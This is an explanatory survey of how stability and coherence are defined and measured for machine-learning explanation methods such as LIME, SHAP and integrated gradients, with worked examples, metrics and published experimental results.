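# Stability and coherence as tests of explanations of machine-learning models

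## What stability and coherence ask of an explanation

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of machine learning that tries to find out why a model gives the outputs it does. Modern models, especially neural networks, contain millions of learned numbers, and nobody can read the reason for a decision directly from them. Researchers have therefore built methods that take a model and one of its predictions and return an explanation, a short account of what the prediction was based on, in terms a person can follow. Different methods often return different explanations for the same prediction, so anyone who wants to rely on one needs a way to judge it. Two criteria for judging an explanation are stability and coherence. An explanation is stable if it stays nearly the same when the input changes slightly, and coherent if it agrees with what knowledgeable people already believe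 about the subject.

### Scoring the features

Most work on both criteria concerns feature attributions, which score each input feature for its part in the prediction. Suppose a bank's model takes an applicant's income, existing debt and years in the current job, and returns the probability that the applicant will repay a loan. The average applicant gets 0.60. One applicant, who earns £40,000, owes £15,000 and has held the same job for two years, gets 0.35. A feature attribution for this prediction might give income a score of −0.05, debt −0.25 and years in the job +0.05, so debt accounts for most of the poor result. The scores add up to −0.25, the difference between this applicant's probability and the average applicant's, though not every method guarantees this. When the input is an image, the features are pixels or patches of pixels, and the scores form a heatmap called a saliency map.

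The simplest of the common methods for producing the scores uses the model's gradient, which measures how fast the predicted probability would change if income, debt or time in the job rose by a tiny amount. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes many altered copies of the applicant, runs the model on each, and fits a linear formula to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The formula's coefficients are the scores. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. It starts from the average prediction, adds the applicant's features one at a time, records how far the prediction moves at each step, and averages each feature's effect over all possible orders. Three features have six orders and thirty have more than 10³², so practical versions approximate the average.

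Grad-CAM is a method for convolutional networks, which pass an image through layers of filters. Each filter produces a map of where in the image it responds. Grad-CAM takes the maps from a late layer, multiplies each map by the average gradient of the predicted class's score with respect to it, and adds the results into a coarse heatmap.

Grad-CAM and plain gradients need access to the model's internals, while LIME and the general form of SHAP only need to run the model. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) treat this distinction as basic in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*.

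### Stability and determinism

Suppose a second person applies to the bank with the same debt and job history but £100 more in yearly income, and the model again returns 0.35. If the attribution is now income −0.22, debt −0.08 and years in the job +0.05, the explanation is unstable, because the main reason has moved from debt to income although the input has hardly changed and the prediction has not changed at all. A clerk who advised the first applicant to pay off debt would have to advise the second to increase their income.

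Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, require stability only for small changes in the input that leave the model's response nearly identical. If the extra £100 had carried the second applicant over a cut-off inside the model and raised the probability to 0.70, a new explanation would have been appropriate.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measure stability by comparing the change in the explanation with the change in the input, and they give two reasons for wanting it. An explanation has to stay roughly constant near a point if it is to hold around that point. People also want to use an explanation in place of the model, to work out what the model would do with a slightly different applicant, and only a stable explanation allows that. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) adds that people tend to assume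 an explanation for one case carries over to cases that look alike, and may act on that assumption even where it is false.

How stable an explanation should be is less clear when the model's own output changes quickly with its input. Subhash and colleagues distinguish this sensitivity of the model from the sensitivity of the explanation. An accurate explanation of a fast-changing model may have to change fast too. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think the answer depends on the explanation's purpose. They imagine an image classifier that relies partly on the object and partly on background noise, which matters for some pictures and not for others. An engineer debugging the classifier probably wants the explanation to include the noise, because it affected the output. Someone who wants to understand the objects as well as the classifier needs the explanation to keep to what the model uses consistently.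 Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest that this person may need an explanation that is more stable than the model.

Determinism is a narrower requirement that repeated runs on the same input and the same model should give the same explanation. A plain gradient always meets it because nothing in the calculation is random. LIME draws its altered copies at random, so its scores can change between runs even when the applicant and the model stay the same. Nauta and colleagues put determinism under "consistency", along with a stronger requirement that two models that give the same outputs for all inputs should get the same explanations. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) keep determinism but drop the stronger requirement, because two models can reach the same answers by different reasoning, and an accurate method should then explain them differently. This disagreement matters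 most for methods that read a model's internals, since a method that uses only inputs and outputs cannot tell two such models apart.

### Coherence and faithfulness

Nauta and colleagues define coherence as agreement with relevant background knowledge, beliefs and general consensus. Loan officers know that heavy debt makes repayment harder, so an attribution that gave a large debt a score of +0.25 would be incoherent. Dembinsky and colleagues describe explaining as a two-stage process in which a method produces information about the model and a person then interprets it. The argument for coherence is that people have to use explanations, and an explanation that connects with what they already know is easier to interpret and accept.

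Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does, whether or not the model does its job well. If the bank's model has learned from odd data to associate more debt with more frequent repayment, a score of +0.25 for debt is faithful but incoherent. Subhash and colleagues point out that without faithfulness, users draw wrong inferences about the model and make bad decisions based on them. Dembinsky and colleagues advise anyone unsure which property to test to treat faithfulness as the most critical.

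The vocabulary for all this is untidy. Subhash and colleagues found papers that use one term for different quantities and different terms for the same quantity; what one paper calls robustness is stability in another and even fidelity in a third. The commonest equivalents are these:

| Property | What it compares | Other names in use |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | Explanations of slightly different inputs | Continuity, robustness, low sensitivity |
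| Determinism | Repeated explanations of one input by one method | Consistency, repeatability |
| Coherence | The explanation and prior knowledge or expert judgement | Plausibility, reasonableness |
| Faithfulness | The explanation and the model's actual behaviour | Correctness, fidelity, truthfulness |

Some of these terms can mislead. Nauta and colleagues use "fidelity" to mean only that a simple stand-in model gives the same outputs as the original, which does not show that it reaches them the same way. "Consistency" sometimes means stability. According to Elangovan and Ting's *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (2026), researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration use it to mean steadiness under small changes to the input.

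"Coherence" also has a second sense, which Nauta and colleagues call internal coherence: the parts of an explanation fit together. A written explanation lacks it if one sentence blames a loan refusal on low income and the next blames it on high income. They call agreement with outside knowledge external coherence. A third sense is consistency over time. *Maintaining Coherence in Explainable AI* (Dix, Turchi and colleagues, 2025) asks whether explanations can have this consistency, which people expect of each other, and proposes ways to flag past explanations that seem to clash with a current decision. An explanation can be coherent in the second or third sense and still contradict what a loan officer knows.

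### What researchers have measured

Nauta and colleagues include stability, determinism, coherence and faithfulness, some under other names, in the Co-12, a list of twelve properties whose names all begin with "co". Six concern an explanation's content: correctness (faithfulness), completeness (how much of the model's behaviour it covers), consistency (determinism), continuity (stability), contrastivity (whether it separates one outcome from another) and covariate complexity (whether its features mean something to a person). Three concern its presentation: compactness (its size), composition (its format) and confidence (whether it includes a measure of certainty). The other three concern the user: context (relevance to the user's needs), coherence, and controllability (how far the user can interact with the explanation or correct it). The list therefore treats stability as a feature of the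 explanation's content and coherence as a relation between the explanation and its reader.

The group used this list to review work published from 2014 to 2020. They searched the titles of papers at twelve large computer-science conferences and kept 361 that introduced, applied or evaluated an explanation method. Of these, 312 introduced a new method, and 33% of the 312 offered only anecdotal evidence for it, typically a few examples that looked convincing. Another 22% ran a study with human users, and fewer than a quarter of those studies (about 5% of the 312 papers) involved experts in the relevant field.

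About 58% of the 312 papers measured at least one property of explanations. They most often measured coherence and a form of completeness that checks whether the explanation accounts for the model's output. Seventy-three papers measured exactly one property, often coherence. Stability was not among the five properties measured most often. The review's catalogue of all 361 papers includes about 60 that tested coherence by comparing explanations with domain knowledge and about 20 that tested stability by comparing explanations of slightly different inputs.

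That survey describes a young field and reports that the share of papers relying only on anecdotal evidence was already falling. Its figures are now dated, but *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) still builds on its Co-12 list to evaluate attributions that explain a model's uncertainty.

The VXAI review by Dembinsky and colleagues covers 362 publications that each proposed a new metric or a variant of one, whereas the earlier review mostly counted uses of metrics. Its last database search was in January 2025. It merges the metrics into 41 groups and sorts the groups under seven criteria. Eighteen groups bear directly on faithfulness, 12 on coherence, 6 on stability and 2 on determinism, and some groups serve more than one criterion. The other three criteria are brevity, coverage (whether the method explains every case) and efficiency.

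The review warns that the number of groups is a poor measure of how well a criterion is covered, since one good metric can be worth more than several weak ones. It also finds that few of the metrics come with a threshold for a good score, so a stability or coherence score is hard to interpret alone. The review recommends comparing it with the score for a naive or random explanation.

### When an explanation looks wrong

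A loan officer who sees a score of +0.25 for debt has good reason to be suspicious. The model may have learned something false, the explanation method may have misdescribed a sensible model, or both may have happened. Nauta and colleagues credit this point to Gilpin and co-authors, and add that looking at the explanation cannot show which of these happened.

Their illustration is a well-known case from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, the inventors of LIME: a bad classifier that tells huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. The possible combinations come out like this:

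| | The method is faithful | The method is unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| **The model relies on the animal** | The heatmap covers the animal. It looks right, and the model is sound. | The heatmap may land on the background. It looks wrong, though the model is sound. |
| **The model relies on the snow** | The heatmap covers the snow. It looks wrong, and it exposes a real flaw. | The heatmap may land on the animal. It looks right and hides the flaw. |

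Dembinsky and colleagues set out the same combinations of working and failing parts, and conclude that a viewer who judges by appearances is right in only one of the four. The bottom right cell is the worst, because the explanation there strengthens trust in a model that should not be trusted. This case is also realistic. Adebayo and co-authors, whose work Nauta and colleagues cite, showed that saliency maps can closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a program that traces the outlines in a picture without using the model. A heatmap that traced the husky's outline would look sensible whatever the classifier had learned.

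An unstable explanation raises the same doubt, because the instability may come from the model or from the method. One way to investigate is to apply the same method to different models. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola did this on a toy dataset with two features. LIME and SHAP gave steady scores for a linear classifier, but for a small neural network their scores varied considerably between some neighbouring points.

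Elangovan and Ting compared different explanation methods on the same models. They used "stability" in a wider sense, to mean that a model's heatmap for an image stays similar after further training. They trained three image networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes and compared each network's heatmaps at an earlier and a later stage of training. To keep changes in prediction from affecting the comparison, they used only the 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly at both stages. With LayerCAM, a method related to Grad-CAM, InceptionV3 was the most stable. Its earlier and later heatmaps overlapped by 0.777 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.699 for DenseNet201. With Grad-CAM++, another related method, DenseNet201 led with 0.690, compared with 0.643 for InceptionV3.

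Elangovan and Ting conclude that stability belongs to the pair of model and method, never to the model alone. The reversal between the two leading networks supports this. But ResNet50V2 came last under both methods, at 0.519 and 0.383, so the model itself probably contributes a good deal. We also cannot tell from the reversal which method described the networks more accurately, or whether either did. To find out, researchers need a model whose workings they already know, such as a small decision tree, and can then check whether each method recovers them.

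## How a stability test is built

A stability test starts from one input and its explanation. The tester collects similar inputs, explains the model's prediction for each of them, and reduces the differences between the explanations to a single number. The same explanation method can come out stable or unstable depending on the choices made at each step. The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) hosts an online catalogue of the metrics in the VXAI review, which lists 19 publications for this kind of test. Their tests differ mainly in which inputs they count as similar.

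A model with two inputs can illustrate each step. It outputs the larger input, f = max(x₁, x₂), and predicts the class "positive" when the output is above 0.5. The explanation is the plain gradient, which is (1, 0) where x₁ is larger and (0, 1) where x₂ is larger, because only the larger input affects the output. Raising x₂ by 0.02 moves the input from (1.00, 0.99) to (1.00, 1.01). The output rises from 1.00 to 1.01 and the class stays positive, but the explanation changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The function follows an example in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017), a tutorial in which Montavon, Samek and Müller proposed continuity as a criterion for explanations.

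### Choosing the neighbours

The inputs similar to the original form its neighbourhood, and the easiest way to generate them is to add random noise to the original. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) draws 50 random points around each image, changing no pixel by more than 0.1. *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) uses tables of personal data and adds normally distributed noise with a scale of 0.05. Small noise makes no sense in a yes/no column, so for those columns it draws replacement values with a probability of 0.03, chosen to keep the number of altered samples small.

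Testing random neighbours of an input shows how much the explanation usually changes nearby, but finding the largest change requires a search. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola search for the neighbour with the largest change in explanation relative to the change in input. They use Bayesian optimisation because most explanation methods are not differentiable from end to end, and each trial requires a full run of the method. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the trials so far and uses it to pick the next point. The search can miss the worst neighbour, so the largest ratio it finds is a lower bound on the true maximum.

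Invented neighbours may be impossible as real cases. Noise could produce a loan applicant with 1.7 dependants, and a model's behaviour on such a person may not resemble its behaviour on real applicants. The tester can instead compare real examples that lie close together. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest this for categorical data, though they call the result a weaker notion of stability. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, also build their neighbourhoods from points in the dataset. However, an unusual applicant may have no neighbours within the radius. Some metrics in DFKI's catalogue instead use a fixed number of nearest neighbours, but these may be far away from such an applicant.

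In the two-input model, the size of the neighbourhood determines the test result. If each coordinate of (1.00, 0.99) can move by at most 0.004, x₁ stays larger than x₂ everywhere, so the explanation never changes and is perfectly stable under any test. If each can move by up to 0.1, about 45% of the possible neighbours lie across the line x₁ = x₂ and get the opposite explanation. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used 0.1 in their experiments, as did Yeh and colleagues. That is a large step for a pixel on a scale from 0 to 1 but a negligible one for an income in pounds, so the number can be interpreted only if the scaling of the data is known.

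### Keeping the prediction fixed

A neighbour with a different prediction may need a different explanation, like the applicant whose extra £100 carried them over a cut-off. Many tests therefore discard neighbours whose prediction has changed. Bhatt and colleagues and Agarwal and colleagues keep only those with the same prediction as the original, which for a classifier usually means the same class. Comparing classes is a coarse check, because with a cut-off of 0.5 it keeps a neighbour whose repayment probability falls from 0.95 to 0.51 but discards one whose probability falls from 0.501 to 0.499. DFKI's catalogue includes a later metric that requires similar logits, the raw scores that a classifier computes before converting them into probabilities.

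Agarwal and colleagues argue that a network can compute the class of two inputs differently even when the class is the same. They trained a small neural network with 100 hidden units to separate points arranged in circles, and made slightly altered copies of some test points. All the copies kept the original's class, but for some of them the network's internal values were far from the original's and close to those of the other class. They argue that a faithful explanation should change in such cases. They therefore keep these copies in the test and divide the change in explanation by the change in the network's internal values, which allows a larger change in explanation for them.

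### Comparing the explanations

The tester now runs the explanation method on the original input and every remaining neighbour. This step takes the most computation. Agarwal and colleagues tested 100 inputs with 50 neighbours each, which makes 5,100 explanations per method. Their version of LIME ran the model on 1,000 altered copies for each explanation, so it needed about 5 million runs for one dataset and one model.

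Randomness in an explanation method can also make it look unstable. If LIME's scores shift by 0.01 from one run to the next, two inputs only 0.0001 apart will show a ratio of about 100 between the change in explanation and the change in input, even if the model treats them identically. To separate stability from determinism, a tester can hold the random numbers fixed, or measure the variation between repeated runs and report it next to the stability score.

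There are several ways to say how far apart two explanations are. In the earlier loan example, two nearly identical applicants got scores of −0.05, −0.25 and +0.05 and of −0.22, −0.08 and +0.05 for income, debt and years in the job. Four common measures give these results:

| Measure | What it compares | Result for the two applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | The size of the differences | 0.24 (identical explanations give 0) |
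| Cosine similarity | The relative weight of the features, whatever the overall size of the scores | 0.54 (identical explanations give 1) |
| Rank correlation | The order of the features, from most negative to most positive | 0.5 (the same order gives 1) |
| Top-1 overlap | Whether the same feature has the largest score | 0 (the same feature gives 1) |

The overlap measure can compare only the top feature, or the top three or ten. Comparing only the top feature suits a clerk who passes on just the main reason, but the score can jump from 1 to 0 when two features with almost equal scores swap places. Whatever the cutoff, the measure ignores the features below it. For heatmaps, a pixel-by-pixel distance treats a slightly shifted highlight as a large change, so testers also use image-similarity measures. One example is the structural similarity index, which compares small windows of the two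 pictures by brightness, contrast and pattern.

The choice of distance measure may affect stability scores more than it affects the ranking of explanation methods. In *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) recomputed their stability scores with Euclidean, cosine and Wasserstein distance (which measures how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one distribution into another). The scores changed a little, but the rankings agreed closely, with a rank correlation of at least 0.92.

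The same procedure works for explanations that are not lists of scores. Nauta and colleagues mention counterfactual explanations, which tell an applicant what would have changed the outcome, such as earning £10,000 more. For these, the tester compares the changes that two similar applicants would have to make.

### Dividing by the change in the input

Write e(x) for the explanation of an input x, x′ for a neighbour, and ‖a − b‖ for the distance between two lists of numbers. The local Lipschitz estimate of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola is

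L(x) = max ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, over all x′ within a distance ε of x.

The name comes from Lipschitz continuity, a property of functions whose output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in their input. Dividing by the input distance means that a neighbour twice as far away may have an explanation twice as different without a worse score. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola limit the comparison to a neighbourhood because nobody expects similar explanations for very distant inputs. Their finite-sample version uses the same ratio but considers only real examples from a dataset X:

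L_X(x) = max ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, over all x′ in X within a distance ε of x.

In the two-input model, moving from (1.00, 0.99) to (1.00, 1.01) changes the input by 0.02 and the explanation by √2, or about 1.41, so the ratio is about 71. Some closer neighbours give a higher ratio. The explanation flips across the line x₁ = x₂, and the nearest point on that line is (0.995, 0.995), only 0.0071 away. For neighbours just beyond that point, the ratio approaches 1.41/0.0071 ≈ 200. The finite-sample version depends on which examples are in the dataset. It would give about 24 if the nearest example across the line were (0.95, 1.02), and 0 if no example across the line were within the radius.

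The estimate has no upper limit in this model. If x₂ starts a distance t below x₁, the worst ratio approaches 2/t, so an input with t = 0.0001 scores 20,000. Yeh and colleagues point out that the same can happen with gradients in deep networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero.

An explanation that flips can still help someone predict the model's output nearby, and being able to do that is one reason for wanting stability. Someone who read the gradient (1, 0) at the starting point would expect no change when x₂ rises to 1.01, and would predict 1.00 when the true output is 1.01. That is a 1% error, though the Lipschitz estimate rates the explanation as extremely unstable. The error becomes serious only further out, for instance at x₂ = 1.50, where the same person would still predict 1.00.

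Another weakness is that the ratio depends on the units used. The two applicants' explanations are 0.24 apart and their incomes differ by £100, so the ratio is 0.0024 with income in pounds and 2.4 with income in thousands of pounds. The estimate is unitless, as Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola call it, only when neither the inputs nor the scores have units. They use it to compare methods and do not propose a value that counts as good.

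*Explainable Deep CNNs for MRI-Based Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* (2020) describes a stability test on brain scans that takes its reference value from the data. The score is the sum of absolute differences between two heatmaps, divided by the Euclidean distance between the scans. The researchers compare it with the typical distance between heatmaps of different scans, and expect a stable method to score far lower. The idea is sound, but as written, the score is a ratio and the reference is a plain distance. The two are only comparable if the reference distances are also divided by the distances between the scans.

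### Leaving the division out

Yeh and colleagues drop the denominator. Their max-sensitivity is

S(x) = max ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖, over all x′ within a distance r of x.

Their main reason is that a tester can estimate this measure reliably from random samples. It stays finite whenever the explanation scores are bounded, even where the Lipschitz estimate does not. In the two-input model it is 1.41 for every radius that reaches across the line, however close to the line the input starts. If each coordinate can move by up to 0.1, nearly half of all neighbours show the full change, so 50 random draws will almost never miss it. The Lipschitz estimate is much harder to find by random sampling. Only about 0.3% of the neighbourhood gives a ratio of at least 100, which is half the true maximum, so a set of 50 draws would find one only about one time in seven.

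The score S(x) can never exceed r times the score L(x). In the example, that limit is 0.1 × 200 = 20, which is too far above the actual value of 1.41 to be informative.

Max-sensitivity has no denominator, so a method that gives attribution scores ten times as large would look ten times as unstable. Yeh and colleagues therefore rescale every explanation to length 1 before comparing. The largest possible distance is then 2, for explanations that are exact opposites, and a distance of 1.41 means that two explanations are perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0. On 50 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, the average max-sensitivity was 1.16 for gradients multiplied by the image and 0.93 for integrated gradients, a method that adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. These are large changes, since two explanations at a distance of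 1.16 have a cosine similarity of only about 0.33.

A maximum reflects only the worst neighbour, so a method that behaves well almost everywhere can still score badly. Bhatt and colleagues also define an average sensitivity, which is the mean distance between e(x) and e(x′) over the neighbourhood, with weights that the tester can choose. In the two-input model, 45% of the neighbours have an explanation 1.41 away from that of x and the rest have the same explanation as x, so the average with equal weights is 0.64. Testers usually then aggregate across inputs to get one figure for a dataset. Yeh and colleagues averaged over their 50 images, and Agarwal and colleagues compared medians.

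### Dividing by the model's own behaviour

The three relative stability scores of Agarwal and colleagues use percentage changes, so that methods with very different ranges of scores become comparable. Write m(x) for the numbers in one of the network's hidden layers and z(x) for its logits. The scores are relative input stability (RIS), relative representation stability (RRS) and relative output stability (ROS):

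RIS(x) = max ‖(e(x) − e(x′)) / e(x)‖ / max(‖(x − x′) / x‖, ε_min)

RRS(x) = max ‖(e(x) − e(x′)) / e(x)‖ / max(‖(m(x) − m(x′)) / m(x)‖, ε_min)

ROS(x) = max ‖(e(x) − e(x′)) / e(x)‖ / max(‖z(x) − z(x′)‖, ε_min)

The outer maximum is taken over neighbours with the same predicted class, and the divisions inside the bars are done feature by feature. Higher scores mean less stability. RIS divides by the change in the input, like the Lipschitz estimate. RRS divides by the change in the network's internal representation, so a method is penalised less when the network itself processes the neighbour differently. ROS divides by the change in the logits, so it can be used when the tester has no access to the model's internals. The small constant ε_min keeps the denominator from reaching zero.

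It does nothing for the numerator, and there the two-input model breaks the formula. The original explanation is (1, 0), so the percentage change of the second score is a division by zero. An implementation has to set a floor, a smallest value by which it will divide, and that floor then determines the result. For the step from (1.00, 0.99) to (1.00, 1.01), suppose a small network computes the maximum from two hidden units, x₂ and x₁ − x₂. The output f stands in for the logit. The scores come out like this:

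| Score | Denominator | With a floor of 0.01 | With a floor of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIS | 0.0202 | 4,950 | 49,500 |
| RRS | 2.00 | 50 | 500 |
| ROS | 0.01 | 10,000 | 100,000 |

RRS is far lower than RIS because the unit x₁ − x₂ goes from 0.01 to −0.01, a change of 200%, while the input changes by only about 2%. RRS should allow for this kind of change in the representation. ROS is highest because the output hardly changes. For the neighbour (0.99, 1.00), the output does not change at all, so ROS would also depend on ε_min. Zeros in the input are a problem too, because RIS divides by the input values and a "no" in a yes/no column is usually stored as 0.

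Agarwal and colleagues also derive an upper limit on RIS, equal to RRS times a constant that reflects how quickly the hidden layer can change with its input. In their experiments the limit held and was on average 233% above the measured values. But the derivation takes the percentage change of a whole list of numbers, and it does not carry over to changes taken feature by feature. In the two-input model the constant is below 2.5, yet RIS is 99 times as large as RRS. Dividing by the length of the whole explanation would remove both problems, giving a numerator of 1.41 without any floor and an RIS of about 100.

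### Averaging the drift

The Explanation Reliability Index (ERI) of Sengupta and colleagues is built on an average. They define the drift Δ(x) as the mean distance between e(x) and the explanation after a small random change, and convert it into a score:

ERI(x) = 1 / (1 + Δ(x))

An explanation that never changes scores 1, a drift of 1 gives 0.5, and the score approaches 0 as the drift grows. Sengupta and colleagues use the mean because they want to describe ordinary conditions, such as sensor noise, and leave out neighbours that only a deliberate search would find. They do not divide the drift by the change in the input, so the score depends on how much noise the tester adds, and almost any method will score close to 1 if the noise is small enough. In the two-input model, a drift of 0.64 gives an ERI of 0.61, but the ERI is exactly 1 when the coordinates move by at most 0.004.

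The index has five variants, which apply the formula to different kinds of change. ERI-S uses input noise and is the closest to the scores above. It divides the Euclidean distance by the length of the original explanation.

ERI-R concerns redundant features. If a dataset contains the temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, the second column adds no information, and Sengupta and colleagues hold that it should not change which factors look important. To test this, they make one feature a near copy of another, x_j = αx_i + √(1 − α²)·Z, where Z is independent noise and α approaches 1. They then remove the copy and compare the new explanation with the old one, leaving out the copy's score.

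ERI-M compares explanations of the same input from successive versions of a model, ERI-T compares explanations at consecutive moments in a time series, and ERI-D compares average explanations before and after a mild shift in the data. ERI-M and ERI-D go beyond stability in the narrow sense because ERI-M varies the model and ERI-D varies the whole population of inputs, instead of one input.

### The experiments of 2018 and 2022

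Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola ran the first systematic comparison with a neighbourhood score of this kind. They used a radius of 0.1 and limited the search to 200 evaluations per input, or 40 for LIME and SHAP, which take longer to run. On standard tabular datasets, they trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, and compared LIME with SHAP. Two extremely close inputs from a Boston housing dataset received considerably different explanations. For COMPAS, a criminal-justice dataset with categorical columns, they used the finite-sample version of the score with a logistic regression model and about 600 test cases.

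They then moved to images and added five methods that either use a network's gradients or activations or cover up parts of the image. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they added mild random noise to a digit. The network's confidence barely changed, but the explanations shifted, in some cases dramatically. Searching for the worst neighbour clearly affected all the methods, and LIME most. They attribute LIME's greater sensitivity to it scoring a small number of image patches instead of single pixels.

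In the best-known case, the search altered a photograph of a bull mastiff so slightly that a person would see almost no difference. ResNet, a deep network for classifying photographs, gave both versions the same class, with a confidence of 0.7308 for the original and 0.7307 for the altered copy, but the saliency map changed markedly. The search was too slow to repeat over many photographs, so this case shows that such neighbours exist but not how common they are.

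They concluded overall that most methods were not robust, and that methods which only run the model on altered inputs were less stable than gradient-based ones. The smaller search budget for LIME and SHAP does not undermine this, because a shorter search tends to find smaller maxima, which makes a method look more stable. LIME's random sampling may have made it look less stable, since sampling noise adds to the measured change.

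Agarwal and colleagues used three tables of personal data: 1,000 clients of a German bank, 18,876 defendants from the COMPAS records, and 48,842 people in the Adult dataset, which is used to predict whether income exceeds $50,000. They trained a logistic regression and a neural network with one hidden layer on each dataset. They compared seven ways of assigning scores, including random numbers as a control, on 100 test points with 50 neighbours each.

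No method was completely stable. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the input, was the most stable by RRS and ROS and beat the others by 12.7% on average. Its advantage is partly due to the set-up, because the researchers used the same scale, 0.05, for SmoothGrad's noise and for generating the neighbours. The median RIS was always lower than the median RRS and ROS, but the scores have different denominators, so only the order of the methods within one score is informative.

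### The ERI benchmark of 2026

These older experiments covered small tables of data, simple networks and a few photographs. Sengupta and colleagues extended the testing to changes in the model and changes over time with a benchmark called ERI-Bench. It covers brain recordings (EEG), movement data from smartphones (HAR), hourly electricity demand in five Norwegian zones, and small photographs (CIFAR-10). The models are small feed-forward networks for EEG and HAR, an LSTM (a network for sequences) for electricity, and a ResNet for the photographs. They repeated each test with 10 random seeds and 500 random samples.

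For integrated gradients, the scores are as follows. Higher is better.

| Data | Input noise (ERI-S) | Redundant features (ERI-R) | Model versions (ERI-M) | Over time (ERI-T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain recordings | 0.997 | 0.971 | 0.68 | 0.977 |
| Smartphone movement | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.32 | unclear |
| Electricity demand | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Photographs | 0.992 | 0.812 | 0.987 | not tested |

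Sengupta and colleagues print many of these figures in a table of drift, where higher would be worse, but their appendices discuss the same numbers as reliability scores. For movement data over time they list 0.0034, which means almost perfect reliability if it is a drift and almost none if it is a score. The same table gives SHAP a value of −0.29 for model versions on the movement data. Neither an average distance nor 1/(1 + average distance) can be negative, so at least some of the published numbers do not follow the definition of the index. An appendix describes ERI-M as a cosine similarity, which can be negative.

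With that caveat, the input-noise scores look much better than the results from 2018 would suggest. On the photographs, integrated gradients moved by under 1% of their length on average, whereas Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had found that tiny changes affected the same method significantly in their MNIST test. The two tests used different data and models, and they also measured different things. The average change under random noise can be small while a search still finds a nearby input with a very different explanation, so a tester who reports only one of these numbers gives an incomplete result. SHAP did worse than integrated gradients in the new benchmark as well, scoring about 0.95 for input noise on the brain recordings and 0.76 on the movement data.

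Redundant features caused larger problems. When the researchers duplicated one sensor channel in movement data, integrated gradients split the credit almost evenly, giving 0.42 to the original and 0.40 to the copy. Their own method, MCIR, gets a perfect score throughout the benchmark, but they acknowledge that its drift is zero by construction. MCIR measures what each feature adds to the information in closely related features. By the researchers' own proof, two identical columns therefore both score zero, even if those columns hold the most important information in the dataset.

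Sengupta and colleagues also checked whether reliable explanations were useful. They measured how well a model could predict the target from only the features that an explanation ranked highest, using R², the share of the variation in the target that the model accounts for. A constant explanation, identical for every input, had a perfect ERI-T of 1 but an R² of about 0. Gradients multiplied by the input had the highest R², 0.87, and the lowest ERI-T, 0.21. The researchers conclude that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation. The constant explanation supports the claim that reliability is not sufficient, but the gradient result makes it harder to defend the claim that reliability, at least over time, is necessary.

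## Why explanations change when the input barely does

A stability score measures how much an explanation changes, but the change can have three causes. The model's gradient may change sharply near the input, in which case an accurate explanation has to change too. The explanation method may rely on random samples, so its scores differ from run to run even on the same input. Or the scores may depend on an arbitrary setting, such as the baseline in integrated gradients or the kernel width in LIME. The baseline is the reference input where the integration path starts, and the kernel width sets how quickly the weights of altered copies of the input fall with distance from the original. The remedy depends on the cause. For example, drawing more samples reduces random variation but doesn't help when the gradient changes sharply.

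### Similar images, same label, different heatmaps

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for tiny changes to photographs that would alter the explanation but not the predicted label. They used 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, classified correctly, and tested plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input and passes the differences back to the pixels. No pixel could change by more than 8, presumably on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

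Each search took 300 small steps. Every step changed the pixels in the direction that most increased the difference between the new heatmap and the old one. At the end, the search kept the most different heatmap among the images that still had the original label. One version lowered the scores of the most important pixels, another pushed the heatmap's centre of mass as far as possible from where it started, and a third pulled the heatmap into a chosen region. In a photograph of a trailer truck, the third version moved the focus of all three explanation methods to a cloud above the truck, and the network still classified the image as a trailer truck.

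As a control, Ghorbani and colleagues raised or lowered every pixel's value by 8 at random. On average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000. Changes found by search altered the heatmaps far more. The random changes looked milder than the 30% figure suggests. A thousand pixels is about 2% of a photograph at the usual size of 224 × 224, and they report that random changes disturbed small pockets of the heatmap but left its overall shape much the same. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to attack.

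They also attacked influence functions, which explain a prediction by scoring how much each training example contributed to it. They trained a network on 1,000 images to tell roses from sunflowers. After changes of size 8 to the input image, on average only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five.

Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the difference between the heatmaps to the fragility of the network, and do not conclude that the explanation methods are broken. A plain gradient correctly measures how sensitive the network is at one exact input, both before and after the input changes.

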